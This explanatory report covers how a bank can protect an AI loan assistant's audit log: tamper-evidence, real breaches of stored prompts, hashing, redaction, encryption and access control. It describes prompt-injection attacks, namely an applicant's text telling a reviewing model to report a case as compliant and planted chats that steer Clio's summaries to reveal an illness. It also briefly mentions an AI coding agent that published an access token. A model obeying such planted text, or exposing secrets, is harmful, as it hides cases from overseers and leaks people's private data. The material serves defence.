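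Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a public log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than their system where the parties already agree on an auditor, but they didn't test their system against either. Anchoring makes more sense when two companies in different countries share no regulator and dispute what their agents agreed to. For the bank, a regulator and a few witnesses would give most of the benefit without the blockchain.

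The table compares how the methods work once a record is under a lock or covered by a commitment. None of them stops a thief from copying records or an employee from reading them without a good reason.

| Storage method | Employee, intruder or AI agent alters old records | Bank rewrites its own history | Bank shows overseers different histories | Someone deletes the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
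| Ordinary file or database | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Lock that some staff can remove | Prevents it, except by those staff | No protection | No protection | Prevents it, except by those staff |
| Lock that nobody can remove, in the bank's account | Prevents it | Prevents it, unless the bank closes the account | No protection | Prevents it, unless someone closes the account |
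| The same lock, in the auditor's account | Prevents it | Prevents it | Reveals it to overseers who consult the auditor's copy | Prevents it, unless the auditor's account closes |
| Timestamping service | Reveals it | Reveals it, unless the bank timestamped a second version at the time | No protection | Reveals it, if the timestamps survive elsewhere |
| Regulator that stores hourly hashes | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it to overseers who compare their hash with the regulator's | Reveals it |
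| Several witnesses | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it, if the overseers' witnesses include an honest one in common | Reveals it |
| Public blockchain | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it, if overseers use the same address for the bank | Reveals it |

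## How stored prompts and outputs are stolen

A thief can copy every record in the bank's log without breaking its hash chain or changing any locked files. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders reached stored AI conversations through badly protected storage, suppliers, and copies that customers didn't know existed. Attackers can also plant text in a log to attack the program or AI model that later reads it.

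One prompt can end up in several stores. The bank keeps it in the audit log because the law requires one. Developers may keep a debugging copy to trace errors, and managers may keep an analytics copy to learn how people use the assistant. The company that runs the model may keep another to look for abuse, such as fraud. No one has identified the leaked data in any of the cases below as a legally required audit log. But the text is much the same in all these copies, so a thief could reach an audit log by the same routes. The remedies differ because a company can often delete an analytics copy, or never make one, while the bank has to keep its audit log for at least six months.

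### Storage that anyone could open

302.ai passes its customers' requests on to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026, the security news site Cybernews reported that anyone on the internet could open one of the company's storage areas in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It contained 17.6 million files totalling 22.7 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Images, video and audio took up nearly all of the space, but the files also included more than 144,000 chat logs. These recorded users' prompts, the answers, the model, times and cost, much the same fields as the bank's log. Some users had typed in their dates of birth and home addresses.

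Several of the logs came from a sex-doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. Customers had written to the manufacturer and probably didn't know that 302.ai was storing their messages.

302.ai's data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. The researchers thought someone had probably left the storage open by accident, and they found no evidence that criminals had copied the files. Outsiders can rarely rule out copying, because only the owner's access records, if any exist, can show who downloaded what.

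The mixture of chats, attachments and generated videos suggests that this was ordinary product storage, but the same wrong setting on an audit log would expose all 144 GB of the bank's records. Blocking public access for the whole cloud account would have prevented the leak, because one engineer's mistake could not then have opened a store to the public. The bank could also set up a computer outside its network to try opening the log without a password every hour and alert staff if it succeeds.

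In January 2025, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek left a log database open without a password. Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found it "within minutes" of starting to look (Fortune, 2025). The database contained chat histories, log entries, operational details and API secrets, which are keys that give one program access to another. It looks like a debugging and operations log in which developers had let users' conversations and the company's keys accumulate together.

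Wiz also found that the database gave visitors full control over its operations, so they could probably have changed or deleted records as well as read them. If the bank left its audit log exposed in this way for a week, the log would lose much of its value as evidence, because any applicant or employee could argue that a stranger had edited it. Commitments stored outside the bank could be used to check whether records written before the exposure had been changed, but not records written during it.

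Requiring a login does not protect stored chats if anyone can create an account. Chat & Ask AI is an app that connects users to several companies' models. Its developers had set up Google's Firebase platform in a way that let outsiders register as authenticated users and read the app's stored data. An independent researcher told 404 Media that he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He analysed a sample of a million messages, which came with complete chat histories and timestamps.

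Keeping logs only briefly gives limited protection if anyone can access the server that stores them. A server belonging to Vyro AI, which makes image and chat apps, held only several days of logs at a time. But search engines had indexed it as early as February, according to Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, so it may have been open for months. Anyone who copied the logs every few days could have collected everything recorded while the server was open. The logs also contained access tokens, which keep a user logged in, so a thief could have taken over accounts and read chats that were no longer in the logs.

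### A breach at a supplier

In the autumn of 2026, attackers stole copies of Notion customers' conversations that had been made for analytics, without breaking into Notion's own systems. Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, used a company called Fireworks AI to run some of its models and to sort chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI.

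Fireworks suffered two breaches in October. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, a criminal group took account and billing information and secrets, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines, and took datasets and more billing records. The timing suggests that Notion's transcripts were stolen in this second breach. If so, the data was three companies away from the people who had typed it. They used Notion, Notion used Fireworks, and Fireworks rented machines from the cloud company.

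Notion (2026) published a timeline that shows how slowly the facts can arrive:

- **2 November:** Fireworks told Notion that thieves had accessed a small set of data. Notion found only artificial test data in it.
- **3 November:** Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks.
- **4 November:** Notion deleted everything it had stored there.
- **6 November:** Fireworks warned that the thieves might have reached real customer data.
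- **8 November:** Fireworks confirmed which data the breach affected, and gave it to Notion to analyse.
- **9 November:** Notion contacted the affected customers.

Deleting the data on 4 November limited what another break-in could expose, but it didn't recover what had already been stolen. Notion also had to rely on Fireworks for a copy of the affected data. A company in this position would do better to save a list of the files the supplier holds, with a hash of each, before deleting them.

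The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas in which its customers work. For the vast majority of those, the transcripts didn't identify the writer or the workspace, and they didn't include the results of tool calls. These omissions probably limited the harm more than anything Notion did afterwards. But an unlabelled transcript still contains whatever the user typed, which could include a company's name and its planned takeover of a rival. Notion advised affected customers to replace any password or API key that they had pasted into its assistant.

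Thieves can turn such keys into money quickly. Fireworks described its breaches as part of a wider series of attacks that Google's security researchers call LLMjacking, in which criminals use stolen credentials to run AI models at someone else's expense. Greig reports that some victims' bills rose by more than $100,000 in a day. A key in a log may therefore attract thieves who have no interest in the logged conversations.

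For the bank, any company that receives log text could be in Fireworks' position, including one that sorts complaints or an auditor with a full second copy. A supplier that only sorts chats into categories needs the text of each one for a few seconds. Notion could have limited the damage by having Fireworks return the category and delete the transcript immediately. An auditor can't always delete records that quickly, since it may need to look at the same case twice. Instead of sending the auditor a copy, the bank could let it read records on the bank's own systems.

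### Fake secrets in two million prompts

Between July and November 2026, a team led by HD Moore at the security company Dragos tested whether anyone was reading prompts that customers send to AI services. Moore described the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). The team sent about two million prompts, each containing fake secrets known as canary tokens. These included web links that existed nowhere else and working keys to empty AWS accounts. AWS recorded each attempt to use the keys.

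Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, any use of it meant someone had read that prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the researchers could also tell which service, model and privacy setting the prompt had gone through. To map the route each request took, they included a link to an image, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. They also sent slightly faulty requests and read the chain of error messages that came back. Of the approximately 2,000 routes they traced, several hundred included a system they couldn't identify.

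*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into three companies that run AI models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took all of the couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one company during a few short periods in late October. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more secrets, and attempted to create users so that they could get back in later. The companies were also handling real customers' requests, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

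In that largest theft, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the company had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, which would make this interception rather than the theft of a stored log. But the keys could also have come from a debugging log that recorded all incoming requests, including rejected ones, and KBY Technologies notes that nobody has confirmed the cause.

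Canary tokens reveal only readers who use them. Someone who stole prompts to study a rival's plans or train another model would have no reason to try an AWS key, so the three breaches are a minimum. Several companies confirmed incidents of their own after the study came out, which makes it more credible.

The bank could use the same method on its audit log by adding canary tokens to the invented applications that test its harness each night. If it ran two a night and gave each invented applicant a unique email address, 180 days of logs would contain 360 such addresses. A thief who copied a random 1% of the applications would have a 97% chance of taking at least one. The bank would be alerted when somebody wrote to one of these addresses, perhaps as part of a scam. That might take months, since criminals may be slower to use personal data than AWS keys. The bank would also have to store the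 list of invented applicants separately from the log and give a copy to its auditor, who would otherwise count them as customers.

### Resellers that keep what they carry

The Dragos study found that individual sellers on an online marketplace for AI models collected their customers' prompts without having to break in. The marketplace sends requests to the seller with the lowest price. These sellers offered cheap access and switched on request logging, which is normally a debugging feature, apparently to gather secrets. One person in France, using a Mac on a home internet connection, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand to try to log in to the researchers' servers.

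A customer could reach the marketplace without choosing it. Dragos found another intermediary that was quietly forwarding part of its traffic there. Its operator later told the researchers that the forwarding had stopped.

The bank's simplest protection is to buy access directly from the company that runs the model. Each intermediary sees the full prompt and answer, so using fewer of them leaves fewer companies that could copy the text. The bank's contract could also require the provider to name every company that handles the text. But a contract alone would not have revealed the hidden forwarding, which the researchers discovered only by testing.

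### Why zero data retention failed

Many AI services offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and outputs after answering a request. Dragos found that in two of the three breaches, attackers stole some requests that had this setting switched on. Moore said that a privacy setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

OpenRouter, a service that distributes customers' requests among many companies' models, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had dropped three providers and notified possibly affected customers. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's connection point for a particular model). Some of these were only precautions. OpenRouter stated that the tests had shown no breach of its own systems, and it plans to run similar tests regularly. It hasn't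 named the three providers, and neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has confirmed that they are the three in which Dragos found attackers.

Three providers have published accounts of what went wrong, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarises. The table compares them with the marketplace sellers.

| Incident | How outsiders could read the text | Would zero retention have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI, requests from June and July 2026 | An AI coding agent published an access token for a private store of prompt samples. Someone downloaded the samples and searched them for credentials. | Yes, because the thief took stored text |
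| Phala, 21 October to 8 November 2026 | An attacker took over a server that lacked some of its usual protections, and could read requests as the server processed them | No, because the attacker didn't need a stored copy |
| Novita, dates not given | A routing error sent some requests to the Chinese AI company MiniMax's own service | Only if MiniMax had also deleted the text |
| Marketplace sellers | The sellers switched on logging | No, because the sellers were the ones copying the text |

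Together AI has since made zero retention the default for new accounts. This is a sensible response to its own incident, in which the leaked samples were weeks or months of customers' text stored in one place, but it would not have helped Phala's customers.

Customers can also misunderstand which promise they have chosen. OpenRouter has a setting that excludes companies that train models on prompts, but *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that it doesn't exclude companies that only store prompts. Customers have to exclude those separately, and the default allows storage.

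### MiniMax's security log

The most disputed part of the study concerns a Chinese AI company that Moore's report did not name. Its systems opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. This also happened when the researchers sent prompts to American companies offering the same models. In late November, Reuters reported that Dragos had identified the company as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

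MiniMax published its explanation on 24 November. Its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some of the requests other companies forwarded to it, stored them in a security log, and automatically opened some of them to look for threats. These included addresses from requests marked for zero retention. MiniMax says it has deleted the addresses and switched the system off on the routes it has confirmed. It found no sign in the requests it checked that anyone had disclosed prompts or answers to third parties.

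If this is right, the leak came from an abuse-monitoring copy and shows how a retention promise can be broken by accident. The team that runs the model deletes the prompt, but a separate security team has already saved part of it. That part may be the most sensitive, because a private link can work like a password.

But this explanation doesn't account for some of the evidence. MiniMax's systems typically opened the links two or three days after the request, which is slow for a system meant to stop an attack. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. After the automatic opening of links had stopped, the researchers also saw attempts to download private software code that their prompts had mentioned. The News International reports that MiniMax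 didn't comment on the Feishu chat or the attempted downloads.

Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so KBY Technologies infers that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But the link could also have come from a security log that contained only web addresses. An employee investigating the complaint could have searched that log for the eight characters and shared the result with colleagues, which would be much more innocent than a leak to outsiders. Either way, somebody could still find the full link more than three weeks after the request.

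Atlas Cloud, an American company that resold three MiniMax models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax before there was a full explanation and told its customers to treat any secret they had sent to those models as exposed. The problem may extend beyond MiniMax. Cornelißen reports that a large American provider opened one of the secret links more than two months after a single request to its search service.

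The bank can use canary tokens, here links that alert it when opened, to look for evidence that a provider has broken a zero-retention promise. If someone opens a link three days after the bank sent it in a prompt, somebody must have kept it for those three days. An unopened link doesn't show that the provider deleted the prompt, because the provider may have stored it without looking at the link. No number of these prompts can verify the promise, so the bank should leave out names and account numbers whenever the assistant can work without them.

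### Log text that attacks its reader

An attacker can sometimes steal stored prompts and outputs without direct access to the log. If the attacker can choose some of the text that goes into it, that text may cause the software that writes or reads the log to expose its contents.

The best-known example is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a tool that many Java programs used to write their logs. The flaw became public in December 2021. Log4j treated certain patterns in logged text as instructions to fetch something from another computer, and attackers could use this to make it run a program they had put there. They could easily get such a pattern into a log because programs routinely record what strangers send them, such as usernames and search terms. Later versions of Log4j no longer interpret logged text this way.

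MiniMax's security system had a milder form of the same weakness. The company said it ran software that took web addresses from customers' text and opened them. Anyone who could send a prompt could therefore make MiniMax's computers visit an address of their choice. The addresses in the Dragos study only recorded the visit, but opening a link can also confirm a payment, reset a password or accept an invitation. A monitoring system could check suspicious addresses against a list of known threats without opening them.

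AI models that read logs create a newer version of the problem. A language model receives its instructions and the log as one stretch of text, so it can mistake part of the log for an instruction. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. At the bank, an applicant could write in the "purpose of loan" box that reviewers have already checked this case and that it should be reported as compliant. A human auditor would find this suspicious, but a model asked to list unreviewed refusals might follow the instruction and leave the case out.

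The damage a planted instruction can do depends on what the model is allowed to do. If the model can only write summaries for a person to read, the worst result is a wrong summary. If it can search all 36 million records and send email, the instruction could make it send other applicants' finances to a stranger. The bank should therefore not give one model both abilities. It should also use ordinary software for anything that software can count, such as refusals without a matching review, because a sentence in a text field can't make a database query skip a record.

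The harness should record the hostile text exactly rather than delete it, because it is evidence of the attack and may explain why the loan assistant behaved oddly. Programs that later display or analyse the log should treat it as plain text. The bank can check whether its reviewing model does so by planting a harmless instruction of this kind in one of its invented applications. If the case then disappears from the model's report, the auditor knows that a real applicant could have hidden a case the same way.

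## Recording less, encrypting the rest and controlling who reads it

The first defence is to keep the log small, because thieves can't copy information that the bank never recorded. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has a similar principle called data minimisation, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. A log without any incomes would not be adequate for the bank's purpose, which is to let overseers check the assistant.

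### Going through the loan record

The GDPR doesn't list the fields a log may contain, so the bank has to justify each one. It can keep a piece of information as it is. It can also replace it with a code, hash it, encrypt it or leave it out, but each of these makes some question harder to answer.

| Information | Treatment | Question that becomes hard or impossible to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time, event type, outcome, model and policy versions | Keep | None |
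| Application number | Replace with a code | Regulator: does every refusal match a letter on the printing company's list? (Needs the list of codes) |
| Officer's name | Replace with a code | Court: who refused this loan? (Needs the list of codes) |
| National identity number | Hash with a secret key | Investigator: if the assistant sent the credit agency a wrong number, what was it? |
| Full credit report | Hash with a random value | Auditor: what did the report contain? (Needs the agency's copy) |
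| Prompt and answer | Encrypt | Applicant: which income did the assistant use? (Needs the decryption key) |
| Name, address and phone number | Leave out | Monitoring staff: does the assistant refuse more people from one district? |

The bank could solve the last problem by recording a broad region instead of an address. A region with 50,000 residents reveals little about any one applicant, but is small enough to show a local jump in refusals. The lists that link codes to people belong in a separate system with different administrators, so that a thief who copies the log doesn't also get the lists. Because the bank has those lists, the coded records still count as personal data for the bank.

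It is best to leave information out before the assistant receives the text, so that no copy of the prompt contains it. The affordability prompt in case A-58213 has an income, a rent and a repayment but no name, and the assistant didn't need one. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) sorted the details in real chatbot prompts into those to remove, those to make vaguer and those to keep. For GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, the details to remove included 135 of 152 names, but also 12 of 14 incomes. A loan assistant can't work without the income, so the bank has to test which details its own task needs.

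### Why a plain hash doesn't hide an identity number

A thief can recover hashed identity numbers by hashing every possible number and looking for matches. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so this takes one second at a billion guesses a second. Because the same number always produces the same hash, one pass reveals the identity numbers of all 1.8 million applicants.

The first version of Sharif's proposed log format has this weakness, because its hashes include neither a key nor a random value. A request for a credit check might contain little besides an identity number, which may be easier to guess than a long prompt. The draft does recognise that a record can contain personal data "even in hashed form".

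The bank can add something that the thief doesn't know:

```
Plain hash               H(number)
Hash with random value   H(r || number)
Keyed hash               MAC(k, number)
```

The second method uses a new random value, r, for every record. If r is 128 bits long, a thief testing a billion values a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. This works only if the bank stores r in another system. If r is stored beside the hash, the thief has to make a billion guesses for each applicant instead of a billion in total, but at that rate 1.8 million applicants would take only three weeks.

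The third method is a message authentication code, which uses the same secret key, k, every time. An auditor can then see that one person applied three times under different names without learning who it was. A thief can see that too, and can run the one-second attack again after also stealing k. The bank should therefore keep k in a separate service that computes hashes on request but never releases the key. The harness needs only one hash every nine seconds on average, so the service could be limited to one answer a second. An intruder who controls the harness would then need 32 years to try every identity number.

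### How well software removes personal data from text

Developers who need to read prompts to fix the assistant cannot use hashed ones. They rarely need to know who a prompt is about, so the bank could give them redacted copies, from which software has removed the personal data.

The simplest redaction tools search for patterns, such as the ten digits of an American phone number. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 100 invented CVs containing 900 personal details. Patterns, together with a rule that removed the CV owner's name, caught 89% of the details. They missed the names of all 100 referees, because names don't follow a pattern. Adding a small model that recognises names caught all 900. The combined tool took about 13 milliseconds per CV, while a typical call to a large language model took nine seconds. But the test was easy, since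 all the CVs had the same layout and the 100 referees shared just five names.

OpenAI reports that its Privacy Filter, a model that anyone can download, caught 98% of the personal details in a standard test, but results on more varied text are worse. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the same model on 32 datasets. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared detectors while allowing each one to wrongly flag at most 100 of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of data.

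| Tool and tester | Text | Personal details caught |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter, tested by OpenAI | Standard test set | 98% |
| Privacy Filter, tested by Uppala | English customer-support messages | 84% |
| Privacy Filter, tested by Uppala | Medical text | 82% |
| Privacy Filter, tested by Uppala | English financial documents | 49% |
| Three detectors, tested by Hsu and Berlin | Tax numbers in invented sentences in eight languages | 40%, 64% and 85% |

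Hsu and Berlin measured the 85% on their own detector, using their own definition of a tax number. Uppala counted a detail as caught only if the filter marked exactly where it began and ended, so those figures may slightly understate how well the filter works. The 49% should still worry a bank, because in the financial documents the filter was good at spotting account numbers but missed employers' names and descriptions of benefits, which are common in loan applications.

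Small error rates also add up. If each application mentions one other person, such as a landlord, a tool that catches 98% of names would leave 36,000 of them in the bank's log over 180 days. A tool that catches 49% would leave more than 900,000.

Training a tool on similar text helps it catch more personal details. Uppala found that an older model overtook Privacy Filter on financial documents after training on 500 labelled examples. *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data* reports that a version of GPT-4o-mini trained for the task caught 99% of personal details in one set of educational text. The bank should probably label a few hundred of its own prompts before it relies on any tool, if only to measure how much the tool misses. In the model card for Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) describes the filter as one component of a larger privacy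 system.

### Why prompts are harder than database fields

In a database, the column heading identifies each value, but in a prompt, "31200" could be an income, a postcode or a reference number. In an example from Hsu and Berlin, one detector labelled a credit card number in a German sentence as a tax number, and another labelled it as a phone number. An applicant might also ask what would happen if she earned 50,000, which reveals nothing about her actual income. According to *REDACT* (2026), no earlier public test of such detectors distinguished real disclosures from hypothetical or partly hidden ones.

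People disagree about what is private, too. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to redact parts of documents such as emails, legal papers and medical records. They hid 89% of the details that the researchers considered private in any setting, but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depended on context. Some people hid nearly all of the context-dependent details, while others hid hardly any. The best AI models scored 0.71 out of 1 across all 200 documents, on a measure that rewards hiding clearly private details and penalises hiding harmless text. On the documents that people had also redacted, these models scored 0.81 and the people 0.77. Better software therefore won't settle every case, and the bank needs a written rule about what to hide.

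Redaction can also remove the evidence. *CAPID* (2026) gives the example of a warehouse supervisor who asks about back pain from lifting boxes. Masking the job and the back pain would remove most of the question's meaning. *PII-Bench* (Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models detect personal details adequately but struggle to tell which ones a request depends on. In case A-58213, a tool that masked the income would have hidden the assistant's mistake.

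Even well-redacted logs contain clues about their users. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed every message in which a user stated a trait such as age, gender or religion, then asked an AI model to infer such traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The paper is inconsistent about whether place names were also removed, so the country may have been easy to guess. The model also mistook half of the women for men and didn't put anyone aged 45 or over in the right age group. People who write in ways the model doesn't expect may therefore be less likely to have their traits revealed, but more likely to be given a false profile.

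Redaction is better suited to copies for developers and suppliers than to the audit log itself, because nobody can recover a detail that software wrongly deleted from the only copy. If the detail is encrypted instead, an authorised person can still read it.

### Records that the logging machine can't read back

Many encryption systems use the same key to lock and unlock data. If the logging machine held such a key, an intruder who took over the machine could read the whole log. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys instead. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a record, but only someone with the private key can decrypt it. The bank gives the logging machine only the public key. For each record, the machine takes four steps:

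1. It generates a new random key, the record key.
2. It encrypts the prompt or answer with the record key.
3. It encrypts the record key with the public key.
4. It stores both results and erases the record key.

To read the record, someone with the private key, or master key, recovers the record key and then uses it to decrypt the text. An intruder who controls the machine for a day can read the 10,000 applications that pass through it that day, but not the other 1.79 million in the log.

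As in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, separate record keys let the bank open one applicant's 20 records and no others. The bank can also destroy the key to a single record. If each encrypted record key takes up 100 bytes, all 36 million add only 3.6 GB to a log of 144 GB.

The bank should compute its hash chain or tree over the encrypted records, so that an auditor can check for tampering without being able to read them. The bank still needs signatures or message authentication codes, because anyone who has the public key can encrypt a false record. A fault could also make the machine encrypt records with the wrong key, and the error might go unnoticed until an investigation months later. The bank can test for this every morning by decrypting the records of the invented applications it ran overnight.

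### Splitting the master key

The master key opens all 36 million records, so no single person should hold it. The simplest way to split it is to generate a random string of the same length and XOR the two. For a four-bit key, the result might be:

```
Master key   1011
Share A      0110   (random)
Share B      1101   (master key XOR share A)
```

The bank's compliance officer could hold share A and its auditor could hold share B. Together they can recover the master key by XORing their shares. Either share alone is useless because it is equally compatible with every possible key.

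If the auditor loses share B, however, nobody can read the log again. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids this by letting any two of three parties recover the key. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives a different point on the line. Suppose the key is 7 and the bank picks a random slope of 3. The points 1, 2 and 3 units to the right of the axis then have heights of 10, 13 and 16. Any two parties can draw the line and read off 7, but one party alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that one point doesn't make some keys more likely than others. The regulator could hold the third share.

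The master key is most vulnerable when the parties use it. If the compliance officer and the auditor combine their shares on one computer, its administrator could keep a copy of the master key and open every record later. With threshold decryption, each party instead uses its share to partly decrypt one record key, and the two partial results together reveal only that record key. Nobody assembles the master key, and the parties have to agree again to open the next record.

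Who holds the shares matters as much as the mathematics. If two bank employees hold them, neither can read the logs alone, but the bank's management could order both to cooperate. An outside auditor who holds one of the shares can refuse such an order.

None of this protects text while the assistant is using it. A language model needs a readable prompt, so the harness and the model's provider both briefly have a readable copy. The attacker who took over Phala's server read requests at that stage, so encrypting the log would not have prevented it. Encryption also can't stop an authorised investigator from photographing the screen.

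### Who may write, read and delete

The bank can limit the damage that any one person or program can do by separating their permissions.

| Person or program | Add records | Read times and codes | Read prompts and answers | Delete records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Yes | No | No | No |
| Monitoring staff | No | Yes | No | No |
| Investigator | No | Yes | For one case, with two approvals | No |
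| Key-holder | No | No | Can approve a request but not view the text | No |
| Storage administrator | No | No | No | No |
| Deletion program | No | Expiry dates only | No | After the retention period |

The limits in the administrator's row are the hardest to enforce, because whoever maintains a storage system can often override its settings. Encryption keeps the administrator from reading the text, while locks prevent deletions and outside commitments reveal them.

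Permission to read should also expire. An investigator might get access to the 20 records of case A-58213 for 48 hours. The bank's software should decrypt and display the records instead of giving the investigator the record keys, since the bank can't take back a key that someone has copied. Once access expires, the investigator can't open the records again but may still have notes or screenshots.

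Every reading of a prompt or answer should itself create a record:

```
{
  "time":         "2026-05-11T14:20:09Z",
  "reader":       "investigator-9",
  "approved_by":  ["compliance-2", "auditor-1"],
  "application":  "A-58213",
  "opened":       20,
  "reason":       "Complaint about income figure",
  "expires":      "2026-05-13T14:20:09Z"
}
```

The software that decrypts records should write this access log and store it where readers can't edit it. The auditor can then compare it with the bank's lists of complaints, incidents and audit samples. If someone opened a record that matches nothing on those lists, they may have been snooping, a familiar problem among hospital staff. The access log needs protection too, because it shows who is under investigation, but it is small and contains no financial information about applicants.

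### Studying usage without opening chats

Some questions concern thousands of conversations, such as what customers most often complain about. In 2024 Anthropic described a system for answering these without staff reading individual chats. According to *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024), the system works in stages:

1. An AI model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details.
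2. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups that are too small.
3. A second model gives each remaining group a title and a summary.
4. Another model checks the summaries for private information.

An analyst sees only the summaries. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the bank could cover 180 days of applications for under $900.

No stage comes with a mathematical guarantee, and each depends on a model following its instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker wants to learn a particular person's illness and already knows the person's age, gender and one symptom. If Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 chats, the attacker submits 49 chats that mention those facts and contain hidden instructions to include the illness in the summary. If the victim's chat is grouped with them, the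 group reaches 50 and Clio publishes a summary that may name the illness.

The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using 100 invented medical chats mixed with 1,000 real ones on other subjects. An AI model given only a victim's age, gender and symptom guessed the illness correctly 22% of the time. When Clio ran on Anthropic's Claude models, the best version of the attack raised this to 39%. A more cautious version, which guessed only when a summary named an illness, made a guess for 17% of the victims and was right every time. When Clio ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, the cautious version guessed for 65% and was right 98% of the time.

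The attack became much less effective as the number of chats grew. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the illness from 26% of the target chats among 1,000 others, but from only 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's real system may analyse millions. Still, the few guesses at the larger scale were all correct, and a low average doesn't protect someone whose illness appears in a public summary. When the researchers tested the final check, AI auditors flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed an illness and gave more than half of them the top mark for privacy.

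Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it began a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published summaries from it. Its outside privacy testers had been unable to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations, and that publishing the summaries gives attackers a reason to plant them.

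*Urania* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. It adds randomness and builds its summaries from keywords that several conversations share. If D and D' are two sets of conversations that differ by one, then for any set of possible results S, a differentially private system M satisfies

```
P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D') in S] + δ
```

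Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε limits how much one conversation can affect the results. With ε = 1, including a conversation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. With ε = 25, the factor is 72 billion, so in theory the guarantee provides very little protection.

In practice, even that weak setting helped. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania with ε at 25, only 15% to 51% of the cautious attacker's guesses were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε at 50, between 58% and 100% were right. Stronger settings should protect people better, but even at weak settings Urania's summaries were noticeably less useful than Clio's. The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is weaker for someone who has many.

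The bank has an easier task because it can answer most of its monitoring questions with counts. With ε = 1, the software can report how many applications the assistant referred yesterday after adding random noise that typically changes the count by about one, a negligible error in a total of 1,200. Each extra count covering the same people weakens the protection, and 50 such counts could bring ε to 50. The bank should therefore fix a short list of daily counts and reserve AI-written summaries for its own staff.

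### When an investigation can't wait

One objection to encryption and redaction is that they protect applicants' privacy but let harm continue while investigators wait to read the logs. Suppose referrals jump from 12% to 30% at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The monitoring staff can't read the prompts, the auditor has gone home and the assistant handles another seven applications every minute. A security team tracing a break-in would face the same delay.

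The bank can reduce the delay by keeping a small searchable index beside the encrypted text. The index would hold the times, codes, versions and outcomes that monitoring staff can already read. They could use it to see within minutes that the jump began with a new model version, and switch back to the old one without reading anyone's finances. If an applicant phones to complain, staff could enter her identity number into the hashing service and use the result to find her 20 records.

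The harness can also add simple flags to the index before it encrypts the text. In case A-58213, a flag for any applicant whose income on the form didn't match the database would have let investigators list everyone affected in seconds. They could then have asked the key-holders to open perhaps 20 cases to confirm the cause.

An index only helps with questions that its designers foresaw. For a new question, the key-holders could approve a single search on an isolated machine. The machine might decrypt the past week's 70,000 applications, search them for a phrase such as "maternity leave" and return only the matching application codes. This is slower than using the index and briefly exposes a lot of text on one computer, so it should be rare.

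The bank also needs two of its three key-holders to be reachable at any hour. If they take half an hour to respond, the assistant will handle about 210 more applications in that time, unless the bank pauses it. Letting one person open records alone in an emergency would be faster, but a thief would then need to deceive only that person.

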